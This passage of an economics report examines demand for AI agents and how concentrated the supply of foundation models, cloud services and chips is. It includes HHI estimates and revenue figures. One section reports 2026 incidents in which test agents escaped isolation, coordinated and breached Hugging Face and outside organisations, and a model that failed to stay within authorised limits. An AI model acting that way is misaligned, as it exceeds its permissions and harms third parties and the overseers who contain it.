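The companies in *Working with AI* describe similar limits. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's economists examined about 300 uses of AI and found that 55 per cent had increased the amount or quality of work, while 19 per cent had produced no tangible benefit so far. Other steps in the process limited the gain in 6 per cent of all uses, checking the output cancelled out the time saved in 5 per cent, and the effect was unclear in 8 per cent.

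Interviewees complained most often about the amount of AI output that people had to check (49 mentions). They mentioned resistance from employees 43 times, the need for expert review and testing 42 times, and regulation only four times. This supports Catalini and colleagues' view that checking becomes the scarce resource as AI does more, though in most of the 300 uses checking had not cancelled out the gain from using AI.

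One company had hoped a new system would let it avoid 90 per cent of its planned hiring of claims processors. The system let staff check a claim in two minutes, but they kept spending more than ten. Inc. Russia attributes this to their fear of losing their jobs. They may also have been careful because they could be blamed for a mistake, while the company would keep the benefit of any time they saved. The manager in the travel example had the opposite incentive, and checked too little because her employer bore more of the loss from a bad trip than she did.

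TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* points out that Anthropic interviewed only companies that had adopted Claude and kept using it. The true share of uses without a benefit is therefore probably higher than 19 per cent. Anthropic also relied mainly on interviews and had few financial results to check them against.

### Why revenue does not measure demand for agents

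Providers' revenue has grown quickly, but this doesn't show how much of the demand is for agents, because providers sell chat, agents and access to models to many of the same customers, often together. An employee with a subscription may use chat all week and an agent once. An API customer pays for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and pays the same price per token whether it uses a fixed workflow or an agent.

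Agents also use many more tokens. In Anthropic's June data, chat and Cowork conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, a difference of at least fifteenfold. Types of output that involved more autonomy also tended to use more tokens (a correlation of 0.68).

Suppose a company uses AI for 100 tasks. It handles 90 in chat, at 1,000 tokens each, and delegates 10 to an agent, at 20,000 each. The agent does a tenth of the tasks but uses 200,000 of the 290,000 tokens, so at equal prices per token it accounts for 69 per cent of the developer's revenue. If the developer then halves the tokens the agent needs per task, the agent's share of revenue falls to 53 per cent, although the company delegates as many tasks as before.

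Revenue can also understate what an agent is worth. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said their agents' running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts, such as doctors and senior engineers, whose time the agents saved, so buyers might have paid far more. To measure demand for agents directly, a researcher would need to know how much customers spend on agents and on bounded services when either could do the same job, and how they respond when one becomes cheaper.

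### How the incidents of 2026 changed supply and demand

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

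Nobody had bought these agents to do this, but a buyer has reason to worry if a developer can't keep its own agents inside a test, since the buyer may know less about the model. OpenAI also became more cautious about what it would sell. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Customers could still buy earlier models and the agents built on them.

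Banks responded by tightening control over the agents they already had. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a Reuters story from 23 November, relies on unnamed banking and industry sources. Several banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses. Banks now limit how long agents can work, which systems they can enter and which credentials they hold. They keep passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that agents cannot alter the records. They also prepare backup processes in case they have to shut an agent down.

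One source said the Hugging Face attack made banks more reluctant to adopt the newest models. None of the major US banks has suffered such an incident so far, and all of them still use agents, in areas including wealth management and payments, but they now allow them less autonomy. Limiting how long an agent can work makes a more capable agent less valuable to the banks, because they cannot use its ability to complete longer tasks.

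Banks are even stricter with their customers' agents. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that by October, major lenders were blocking outside AI systems from moving money or making purchases through customers' accounts. The broker Charles Schwab was leaning towards read-only access, which would limit customers to a tool, in the sense used earlier, that could review balances and suggest a plan but would leave the transaction to them.

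Safety is one reason for the ban, as banks cannot reliably distinguish an authorised agent from a malicious program. Banks also stand to lose money, because they depend on deposits on which they pay very little interest, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash every night to whichever account paid the most. Many customers might want such an agent, but their demand will not appear in usage counts while banks block it.

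Rothschild and colleagues expect most firms to limit agents to helping and advising until they can routinely monitor what agents do, respond to failures and settle who is liable. They also expect competition to weaken this caution eventually, because a new firm without old systems to protect can build its business around agents. A new bank could attract depositors by letting their agents move money freely, but it could lose those deposits the next night if a rival offered a slightly better rate.

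## Why might only a few firms supply advanced AI?

A depositor's agent can look for a better rate every night because there are many banks. Far fewer firms can train the foundation model that the agent runs on. The number that can stay in business depends mainly on how training costs compare with what each firm can earn afterwards.

### The costs of building and selling a model

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) identify three main kinds of cost for AI developers. The first is a large fixed cost for pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of general data. The second is a smaller fixed cost for each use they adapt the model to, such as answering patients' questions. The money spent on this training is sunk. The third is the cost of serving each request, which is low.

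Epoch, a research organisation, put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Spending on the most capable models had by then been growing about 3.09-fold a year for 15 years. Korinek and Vipra wrote that simple extrapolation pointed towards trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. However, growth at that rate from Gemini Ultra's cost would reach only about $350 billion in 2030. They expected the growth to slow eventually, because no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy for ever.

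A pre-trained model also creates economies of scope, which means one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A firm that trained its own large model just to plan holidays would have to recover the whole cost from travellers.

A newcomer may have to pay more than an established firm did to build the same model, because computing power, data and skilled staff are scarce. Few firms design and make the chips, and expanding production is expensive. Early developers collected text from the web for free, but in a 2024 count, 79 per cent of US news sites blocked the programs that OpenAI uses to gather it. Owners of large platforms have their own data, as Google does with YouTube. Researchers prefer firms that have plenty of computing power and other leading researchers, so a new firm has to pay extra to attract them.

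*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) treats market power as inherent to the technology. But high costs alone do not determine how many firms there will be.

### How many firms can break even?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than several firms could. If each firm must spend F on training and c on each request, n firms that serve Q requests between them spend nF + cQ. Each extra firm adds F to the total cost, so a market for equally good models is a natural monopoly. But several firms can still survive if prices stay far enough above c to cover F for each of them.

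Suppose each firm decides how many requests to serve, and the price then settles at

P = a − Q/S,

where a is the most that anyone would pay for a request and S is the size of the market. With n identical firms, each ends up serving S(a − c)/(n + 1) requests and earning (a − c)/(n + 1) on each. Its earnings before training costs are the product of the two, S[(a − c)/(n + 1)]². Setting that equal to F gives the largest number of firms that can break even:

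n = (a − c)√(S/F) − 1,

rounded down to a whole number. If a − c = 10, S = 1 and F = 4, there is room for four firms, and a fifth would make all of them lose money.

| Firms | Price above marginal cost | Total spent on training | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Gain to buyers and firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 8 | 7.1 | 22.2 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
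| 4 | 2.0 | 16 | 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 20 | −1.2 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Buyers gain from every extra firm because the price falls. But the combined gain to buyers and firms is largest with two firms, since a third mostly takes customers from the others and still has to pay for its own training. This calculation leaves out any benefit to customers from having different models to choose from. Four equal firms give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,500, well into the range that US authorities call highly concentrated, even though none of them earns more than its costs.

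If the market becomes four times as large, the number of firms that can break even rises from four to nine. It doesn't rise fourfold because more firms means a smaller margin on each request. If the training cost also becomes four times as large, the number goes back to four.

Korinek and Vipra expect both training costs and the market to grow, but consider it unclear which will grow faster. Under the formula, the answer greatly affects how many firms the market has room for. If the training cost triples every year and market size S only doubles, a market with room for four firms has room for three after one year, two after two and one after three. If S quadruples every year instead, the market has room for six after three years.

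### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

F can be treated as given in an industry like salt, where an efficient plant costs about the same however many people buy salt. AI developers, however, decide how much to spend on making a model better. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained that when firms choose their own sunk costs, each spends more on advertising or research in a larger market, because it gains more from having the product that customers prefer. F then rises with S, so the market grows without making room for more firms.

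A standard version of the model makes the result exact. Customers spend a fixed total of S, and N firms with equally good products each earn S/N² before sunk costs. If one of them improves its product by 1 per cent, its earnings rise by roughly 2(N − 1)²/N per cent, which is 4.5 per cent when there are four firms. Let k be the percentage by which a firm must raise its spending to improve its product by 1 per cent. Firms that only just break even already spend as much on quality as they earn, so further improvement stops paying when

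k = 2(N − 1)²/N.

The number of firms the market can support does not depend on its size. If k is 4.5, there is room for four firms whether customers spend $1 billion or $1 trillion, but each firm sinks $62.5 million into its product in the smaller market and $62.5 billion in the larger one. If quality were cheaper to improve, with k equal to 1, there would be room for only two firms, because each would have more reason to outspend its rivals.

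Exact numbers like these depend on details that are hard to observe in a real industry. In *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of the book, Stewart agrees with Sutton that this is a main weakness of such models. Sutton therefore looked for a minimum level of concentration that would hold across many of them. He predicted that where firms compete through this kind of spending, the minimum stays well above zero however large the market becomes. Supermarkets fit the prediction, since even their largest markets remain concentrated.

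AI developers have unusually good reason to spend in this way. Researchers have found scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with the computing used to train it. As Korinek and Vipra point out, these laws reduce uncertainty about how much a larger training run will improve a model.

The theory also holds only if customers will switch to a somewhat better model. The office manager who wants an agent to compare four removal quotes may notice no difference between the best model and last year's. Quality matters more to her when an agent handles the whole move. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99 per cent of the time completes 37 per cent of jobs without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time completes 61 per cent. Demand for agents on long jobs could therefore increase competition on quality and leave room for fewer developers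 than demand for simple services would.

### When rivals compete only on price

So far, prices have stayed above marginal cost even with several firms in the market. But if two firms sell identical models and compete only on price, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, until the price falls to marginal cost. At that price, neither recovers any of its training cost.

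In the earlier example, a single firm earns 25 and keeps 21 after paying for training. A second firm would earn nothing and lose the 4 it spent on training, so it stays out if it foresees this. The threat of fierce price competition leaves one firm charging a monopoly price, however large the market is.

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought competition among the leading developers was close to this kind. Many observers believed prices barely covered the cost of serving requests. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models, partly because their investors hoped for much larger profits later.

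Real models are not identical, and no provider can serve everyone at once. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, include both facts in a model where each provider charges

price = c₀ + κ/(1 − u) + 1/(1 − s).

Here c₀ is the basic cost of a request, κ is the strength of congestion, u is the fraction of the provider's capacity in use and s is its market share. The congestion term is 2κ at half capacity and 10κ at 90 per cent. The last term is the markup the provider can charge because some customers prefer its model even when another is cheaper. This markup is 1.33 for a provider with a quarter of the market and 2 for one with half, in units that depend on how strongly customers respond to price.

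Providers can build more data centres, so congestion keeps their prices up only for a while. But they have to build them in advance, so the quantity model is a reasonable guide to AI. Under some conditions, firms that first choose their capacity and then compete on price charge the same prices as firms that choose quantities.

### Does a lead grow or shrink?

Many digital platforms lost money for years before one firm or a few took most of the market and began to earn monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra compare the forces behind it with those in the market for foundation models.

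| Force | Digital platforms | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale and scope | Large | Similarly large, with training costs rising far faster |
| Network effects, which make a product worth more to each user when others join | Strong | Weak, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins |
| Feedback from users' data | Improves the matching of users with what they want | Supplies training data, but is not the main source of better models |
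| Users' reluctance to switch | Protects the leader | Protects the leader |
| Help from the product in building its successor | Not a factor | A better model speeds up its developer's work on the next one |

The last of these could put the leading developer further and further ahead, if progress does not become harder too quickly. It does not require customers, because a developer could reserve its best model for its own staff.

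Feedback from data does require customers, because users supply data that improves the model and attracts more users. Whether this leads to monopoly depends on how much each round of feedback shrinks or widens a firm's lead. If a firm starts with 10 per cent more data than its rivals and each round cuts that lead to 0.8 times its previous size, the lead falls to about 1 per cent after ten rounds. If each round instead multiplies the lead by 1.2, it grows to about 62 per cent.

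Zhang and Zhang's model contains a threshold of this kind. A firm's stock of useful data, D, changes at the rate

ηQ − μD,

where Q is the amount of use its model gets, η is how much useful data the firm extracts from that use and μ is the rate at which old data loses its value. In their simulation, four firms end up with equal shares if η/μ is below about 1.5, even though one starts with 10 per cent more data. Above 1.5, that firm takes the whole market.

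The figure of 1.5 deserves little weight. Zhang and Zhang did not measure η/μ for any company, and they set it at 1.2 in their main scenario because that is below the threshold. They also report that the simulation closely matches their formula, in which one firm pulls away if

[ηQ/(μD)] × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂.

In this formula, θ measures how strongly customers respond to a better model, and γ(1 − α) measures how much extra data improves one. With the paper's values (θ = 2.5, N = 4, γ = 1.3, α = 0.35 and δ₂ = 0.6), the condition holds whenever the first factor exceeds about 0.38. But that factor is always 1 when a firm's stock of data is steady, so the formula implies a monopoly at every value of η/μ. The formula also has a problem with δ₂, which measures how much faster a model loses value once its developer falls behind. A higher δ₂ should help the leader pull away, but in the formula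 it works against monopoly.

Other simulations in the same work suggest that continued spending matters more than a head start. In them, a firm that permanently raises its research investment by half takes nearly the whole market within five years, and a leader that stops investing loses nearly all its share within three.

It is also doubtful that users' data improves models enough to matter this much. Korinek and Vipra cite *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which the economist Joshua Gans finds that feedback from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. A developer with records of 1,000 office moves may learn a lot from the next 1,000, while one with records of 100,000 has already seen most of the problems.

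Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could strengthen the feedback because they produce data as they work. If an agent arranges a house move, its records show which removal firm turned up and which booking fell through, while a chat about moving contains only the plan. Developers would still need to show that such records make the next agent noticeably better and that rivals cannot get similar ones elsewhere.

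### Which data matters, and will its owners sell it?

Gans's survey covers separate markets for training data, input data and predictions. A developer builds a system using training data, such as the records of past moves. The system then uses input data for each case, such as which removal firms are free this week. The customer buys the prediction, in this case a forecast of which firm will finish on time.

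Training data mainly affects whether a new firm can enter the market, while input data affects the cost and quality of what existing firms offer. In slides on the survey, Gans draws on earlier research to argue that sharing input data changes how hard firms compete but not the structure of the market. For example, if every AI agent that arranges house moves had data on which removal firms were free, the agents would become more alike, but a new firm would still need records of past moves to build its own agent.

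He concludes that market power depends heavily on whether firms can trade data with one another. Any number of firms can use the same data at once, so sharing it would be cheap. The obstacle is that an owner who sells data may create a competitor.

Suppose the single firm in the earlier example owns the only data good enough to train a model. A newcomer that bought a copy would earn 11.1 and spend 4 on training, so it would pay at most 7.1 for the data. The owner's earnings would fall from 25 to 11.1, so it would need at least 13.9 to sell, which is more than the newcomer would pay.

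A newspaper or hospital that does not sell AI has no such earnings to protect and can sell the same records to several developers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report that deals for private data have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that access to data is not currently a barrier in generative AI because of such markets and openly available data.

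Data that anyone can buy for a flat fee may still favour large firms, because the fee adds to each firm's fixed cost and a large developer can spread it over more customers. In the entry arithmetic, raising the fixed cost F from 4 to 6.25 reduces the number of firms that can break even from four to three.

The value of data also depends on how well a firm can use it. Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh (2025), in *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?*, find in a theoretical model that better AI most helps firms that have a lot of data, which increases concentration. Access to data that others have already processed reduces concentration, because it lets firms with weaker AI compete.

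Gans notes that having more sellers of predictions can raise prices when a buyer needs predictions from several of them. Suppose the manager needs two forecasts, each useless without the other. The forecasts cost nothing to produce, and demand for the pair is 10 minus its price. One seller of both would charge 5 for the pair. Two separate sellers would each charge 3.33, for a total of 6.67, because neither takes into account the sales the other loses when it raises its price. A market of specialised services, each with a single supplier, could therefore be more expensive than one general provider.

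### What lets new firms in

GPT-4's lead over other models did not last. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described it as well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a popular comparison based on users' votes. One was xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders, but this gives customers only limited protection from high prices. The threat of a newcomer may keep a few firms' prices low if the newcomer can enter, take some customers and leave without losing much. A developer that has paid for a training run would lose more by leaving, and existing firms can cut their prices once it arrives.

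Better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. If the cost of matching last year's best model falls from 4 to 1, the entry formula gives nine firms instead of four. But the leading firms can use the same algorithms with larger budgets, so last year's abilities may have many suppliers while the newest still have only a few. How much this matters again depends on what customers want done.

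Newcomers can also imitate the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves some of the cost of finding out what works. Synthetic data, which models generate, lets a firm with enough computing power make up for a shortage of human text. Staff who move between firms take their knowledge with them. Most developers shared their research on model design quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they have responded to imitation by publishing less, and rivals now find it harder to catch up. If imitation became very easy, leaders would have less reason to pay for expensive training runs, because others would share the benefit.

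Open-weight models limit what other providers can charge. If a free model costs 1 cent a request to run and saves the customer 50 cents, a better model that saves 60 cents can sell for at most 11 cents. But someone has to pay to train the free model. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and because its first version was too far behind the best models to sell well. Neither reason assures customers that a firm will keep releasing models good enough to hold prices down.

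Firms can also avoid direct competition by offering something different. Some developers make small models that run on a laptop or phone. A relocation company could adapt an existing model using its own records of past moves, which would cost far less than pre-training one. Many firms could therefore sell agents even if only a few train the underlying models.

These specialist firms have to improve faster than general models learn to do the same work. In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, when general models improve by 20 per cent a year and overlap moderately with specialist products, the specialists' accumulated know-how shrinks to less than 30 per cent of its starting level within 15 years. The relocation company would be safer if its advantage came from contracts with removal firms, or from records that nobody else has, rather than from clever instructions to someone else's model.

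## How concentrated is the supply of AI now?

A relocation company that wants to adapt an existing model has many to choose from. On OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to models from many developers, a dozen providers shared the usage in July 2026, and the largest had 19 per cent. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an HHI of 1,149 from these shares. A market of about nine equal firms would have the same score, and the US threshold for a highly concentrated market is well above it, at 1,800. Other ways of counting give AI models scores from about 490 to more than 5,000.

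### Counting usage and counting models

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of usage on OpenRouter, against 33 per cent for models from US developers. Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform rather than a census. OpenRouter's customers are not typical buyers, because they have already chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. The figures also exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from Anthropic.

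The score also measures how much customers use each model, not how much they pay. Suppose five providers each handle a fifth of all requests, but one charges ten times as much per request as the others. The HHI is 2,000 by usage but about 5,300 by revenue, because the expensive provider earns 71 per cent of the revenue.

The figure of about 490 comes from counting frontier models (those near the leading edge) by developer in 2025, and corresponds to about 20 developers with equal shares. Every model counts once, so a developer with ten unused models gets ten times the share of a developer with one model that everybody uses. Epoch's data, on which the count is based, include 164 models for that year, far more than could have competed for first place. The count is better evidence of how many organisations can build such a model than of how many a customer would seriously consider.

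On both measures, supply is much more concentrated by country than by firm. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,000, and the usage shares on OpenRouter give about 5,400. A customer whose employer or government rules out models from one of the two countries therefore has much less choice than the firm-level scores suggest.

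### An estimate from revenue

Anthropic made its revenue public on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares on the stock market. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, bases its $10 billion figure on one unnamed source, and OpenAI declined to comment.

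The latest run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a year) are higher because sales were growing. Anthropic's was $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*, which cites the company's filing. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

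Run rates can be badly wrong. In late September, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, attributed the $70 billion figure to sources familiar with the company's finances. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had estimated OpenAI's August run rate at $40 billion using Anthropic's method of calculation. When OpenAI told them that revenue had grown by 70 per cent, they applied that growth to the $40 billion. OpenAI's own method gave about $50 billion for September.

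Quarterly revenue is a safer basis for an HHI. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only sellers, they would have had 63 and 37 per cent of third-quarter revenue, giving an HHI of about 5,330. Other developers sell models too, but comparable revenue figures for them are harder to find. Google Cloud's $30.7 billion for the quarter, for example, combines AI models with ordinary cloud services and chip sales. The table shows how the HHI changes with the other developers' total revenue and how that revenue was split among them.

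| Other developers' revenue in the quarter (assumed) | HHI if many small firms share it | HHI if one firm earns all of it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5,330 | 5,330 |
| $5 billion | 3,800 | 4,040 |
| $10 billion | 2,840 | 3,570 |
| $20 billion | 1,760 | 3,570 |
| $30 billion | 1,190 | 3,970 |

The revenue HHI would fall below 1,800 only if the others earned more than about $19 billion, nearly twice OpenAI's revenue, and that revenue were spread among many firms. Google's customers were using its models through the API at almost 32 billion tokens a minute, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). At an invented average price of $1 per million tokens, that usage would earn Google about $4.2 billion a quarter. Google also sells subscriptions, and xAI and the Chinese developers have revenue too. If all of these firms together earned $5 billion to $10 billion, which is a guess,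 the HHI is between about 2,800 and 4,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently in the past, but this hardly affects the result. If Anthropic's revenue were a quarter lower by OpenAI's method, the score for the two firms alone would fall from 5,330 to about 5,070.

How the market is defined matters more. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), while Anthropic mostly charges by usage. If consumer subscriptions and business use are separate markets, each company probably has a larger share of its stronger market than of the total.

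### Cloud shares and shared owners

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 63 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their rounded shares were 29, 20 and 13 per cent. Akimitsu gives the cloud market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,410, which is the sum of the squares of these three shares, so it leaves out smaller firms.

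A year later the shares were 26, 19 and 16 per cent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The same calculation gives 1,293. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) also lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4 per cent each, SpaceX (with xAI) at 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 each. Including them raises the score to about 1,340. The market has become slightly less concentrated, mainly because Google gained the three points that Amazon lost.

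These shares cover all cloud services, including hosting for websites and payroll databases. AI services make up only about a third of the market, and the leaders' shares of that third could be quite different.

Some cloud firms also own parts of the model developers. At the share price Anthropic set in November, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, the whole company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding. When a customer leaves Google's Gemini for Claude, Google recovers a little of the lost profit as a shareholder, and more if Anthropic serves that customer from Google's data centres. The HHI is calculated as if Google and Anthropic were wholly separate rivals, so it understates concentration here.

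Anthropic also depends on competitors for its computing. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that it has a $110 billion contract with Amazon that lasts until 2036, and a lease from SpaceX, the owner of xAI, that could end on 90 days' notice starting in 2027. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of the firms it competes with for computing own data centres, design chips and develop rival models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

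The cloud layer is gaining new suppliers, though some come from the model layer. Haranas (2026) notes in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX had never before been among the ten largest cloud firms.

### The chips and the machines that make them

Concentration is much higher among AI chip makers. The table shows Akimitsu's figures for 2025. The accelerator score is calculated from the leading firm's share.

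| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | 74% for three firms | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | About 57% for the largest of three firms | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models | 86% for one firm | At least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | 100% for ASML | 10,000 |

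The accelerator figure is an analysts' estimate and may already be out of date, because Google now sells other operators the processors it used to keep for its own data centres. More chip designers would increase competition in accelerators but would not relieve a shortage earlier in the supply chain, because they would also need advanced packaging and circuits printed on ASML's machines.

A high score at one step doesn't by itself tell a buyer how much more AI will cost. Akimitsu uses a standard rule for this:

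percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of that cost × percentage rise in the input's price.

The rule assumes a small price rise and a producer that already buys its inputs as cheaply as it can. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, but gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price would barely affect the cost of the chip. The danger is that supply stops altogether. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

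Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That was about 53 per cent of its operating costs, so a 10 per cent rise in the price of computing would have raised those costs by about 5 per cent. AI chip makers and data centre owners can therefore affect what AI customers pay without refusing to supply anyone.

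### How long does a lead last?

A high HHI matters less if customers move whenever a leader falls behind.

The best model changes often. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, first place changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed first for about seven weeks. A change counts even when a developer overtakes its own earlier model. Still, a customer who always wanted the best model would have had to switch about every seven weeks, and few businesses can test and install new software that often.

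The lead in revenue has also changed, though more slowly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI that year, partly because of Claude Code. This is strong evidence that a leader can lose its position, but weaker evidence that newcomers can enter, since Anthropic was founded in 2021 and received billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

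Open-weight models put further pressure on the leaders. The best ones are about four months behind the best closed models. If a developer spends $1.2 billion on a training run and can charge extra only until a free model catches up, it has to earn back $300 million a month over those four months. In practice, it can keep selling the model afterwards, because some customers value its other products or don't want to run a model themselves.

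In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that models have already become a commodity. He points out that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. OpenAI also used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, then improved GPT-5 through later training. Grogan concludes that expensive pre-training no longer protects a developer from competition, and that firms that build applications on models are taking over from those that train them.

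Grogan's first conclusion is better supported than his second. The short leads and the small lag of open-weight models suggest that a pre-training run gives little lasting protection. But he wrote in March, and Anthropic's revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. Customers do not pay that much for something they think is freely available elsewhere. Cheap pre-training also does not make it cheap to enter the market if the cost has moved to later training and to the data centres that serve customers.

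The heavy use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter fits Grogan's argument better. Customers may be using cheap models for large volumes of simple work and paying for the best ones where mistakes are expensive, which would reconcile the two.

### What the price cuts show

Developers do compete on price. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is roughly 3.4 per cent of the $17.6 billion or so in revenue it would otherwise have had, and its revenue still rose by 47 per cent over the same period. The loss is noticeable for one quarter, but far from what happens in a market where competition between identical products drives prices down to marginal cost.

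OpenAI has cut prices more aggressively, according to The Straits Times. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two of its other models and is meant for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices and entering data. Buyers mostly use services and fixed workflows for these jobs, and many cheaper models may be good enough to do them.

A lower price per token does not always make a finished job cheaper. A job that takes 100,000 tokens costs $1 with a model priced at $10 per million tokens. It still costs $1 if the model's successor is priced at $5 per million but reasons for longer and uses 200,000 tokens. Token prices have fallen a lot, while estimates of the price per completed task are flat or disputed. The comparison is hard because the newer model may also do the job better, or succeed at jobs the older one could not do.

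### Who earns the profits?

The cloud divisions are very profitable. In the third quarter, Amazon's had an operating margin of 38.7 per cent and Google's 36.2 per cent, according to *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026). Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. The figures cover all cloud business, not only AI.

Model developers earn much less. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, a margin of minus 3 per cent. This included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, its margin was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the previous quarter. Anthropic mainly attributes the operating loss to computing it had to buy at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. (Its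 net loss of $104 billion over nine months sounds far worse, but $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge that grew because investors valued the company more highly.)

OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS, which cites a report in The Information based on an unnamed source. Its adjusted operating margin was minus 109 per cent, up from minus 150 per cent in the second quarter. Only 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so OpenAI has to serve more than a billion who don't, though it has begun to show advertisements.

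A developer can have market power and still lose money, because it may spend its profit from answering requests on training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.8 times its bill for computing and infrastructure, including training. Its prices must therefore, on average, have been well above the computing cost of answering requests. A year earlier, the bill was 2.01 times its revenue.

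Anthropic has to pay for large commitments out of this margin. By 10 November it had agreed to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, nearly as much as its October run rate. Many of its customers have no long-term contract, and the five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue. If one of those five left, Anthropic would still owe most of its suppliers the same amount.

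Investors disagree about how this will turn out. At its November share price, Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect profits far above today's. Business Today reports that the research firm New Constructs valued the company at $150 billion.

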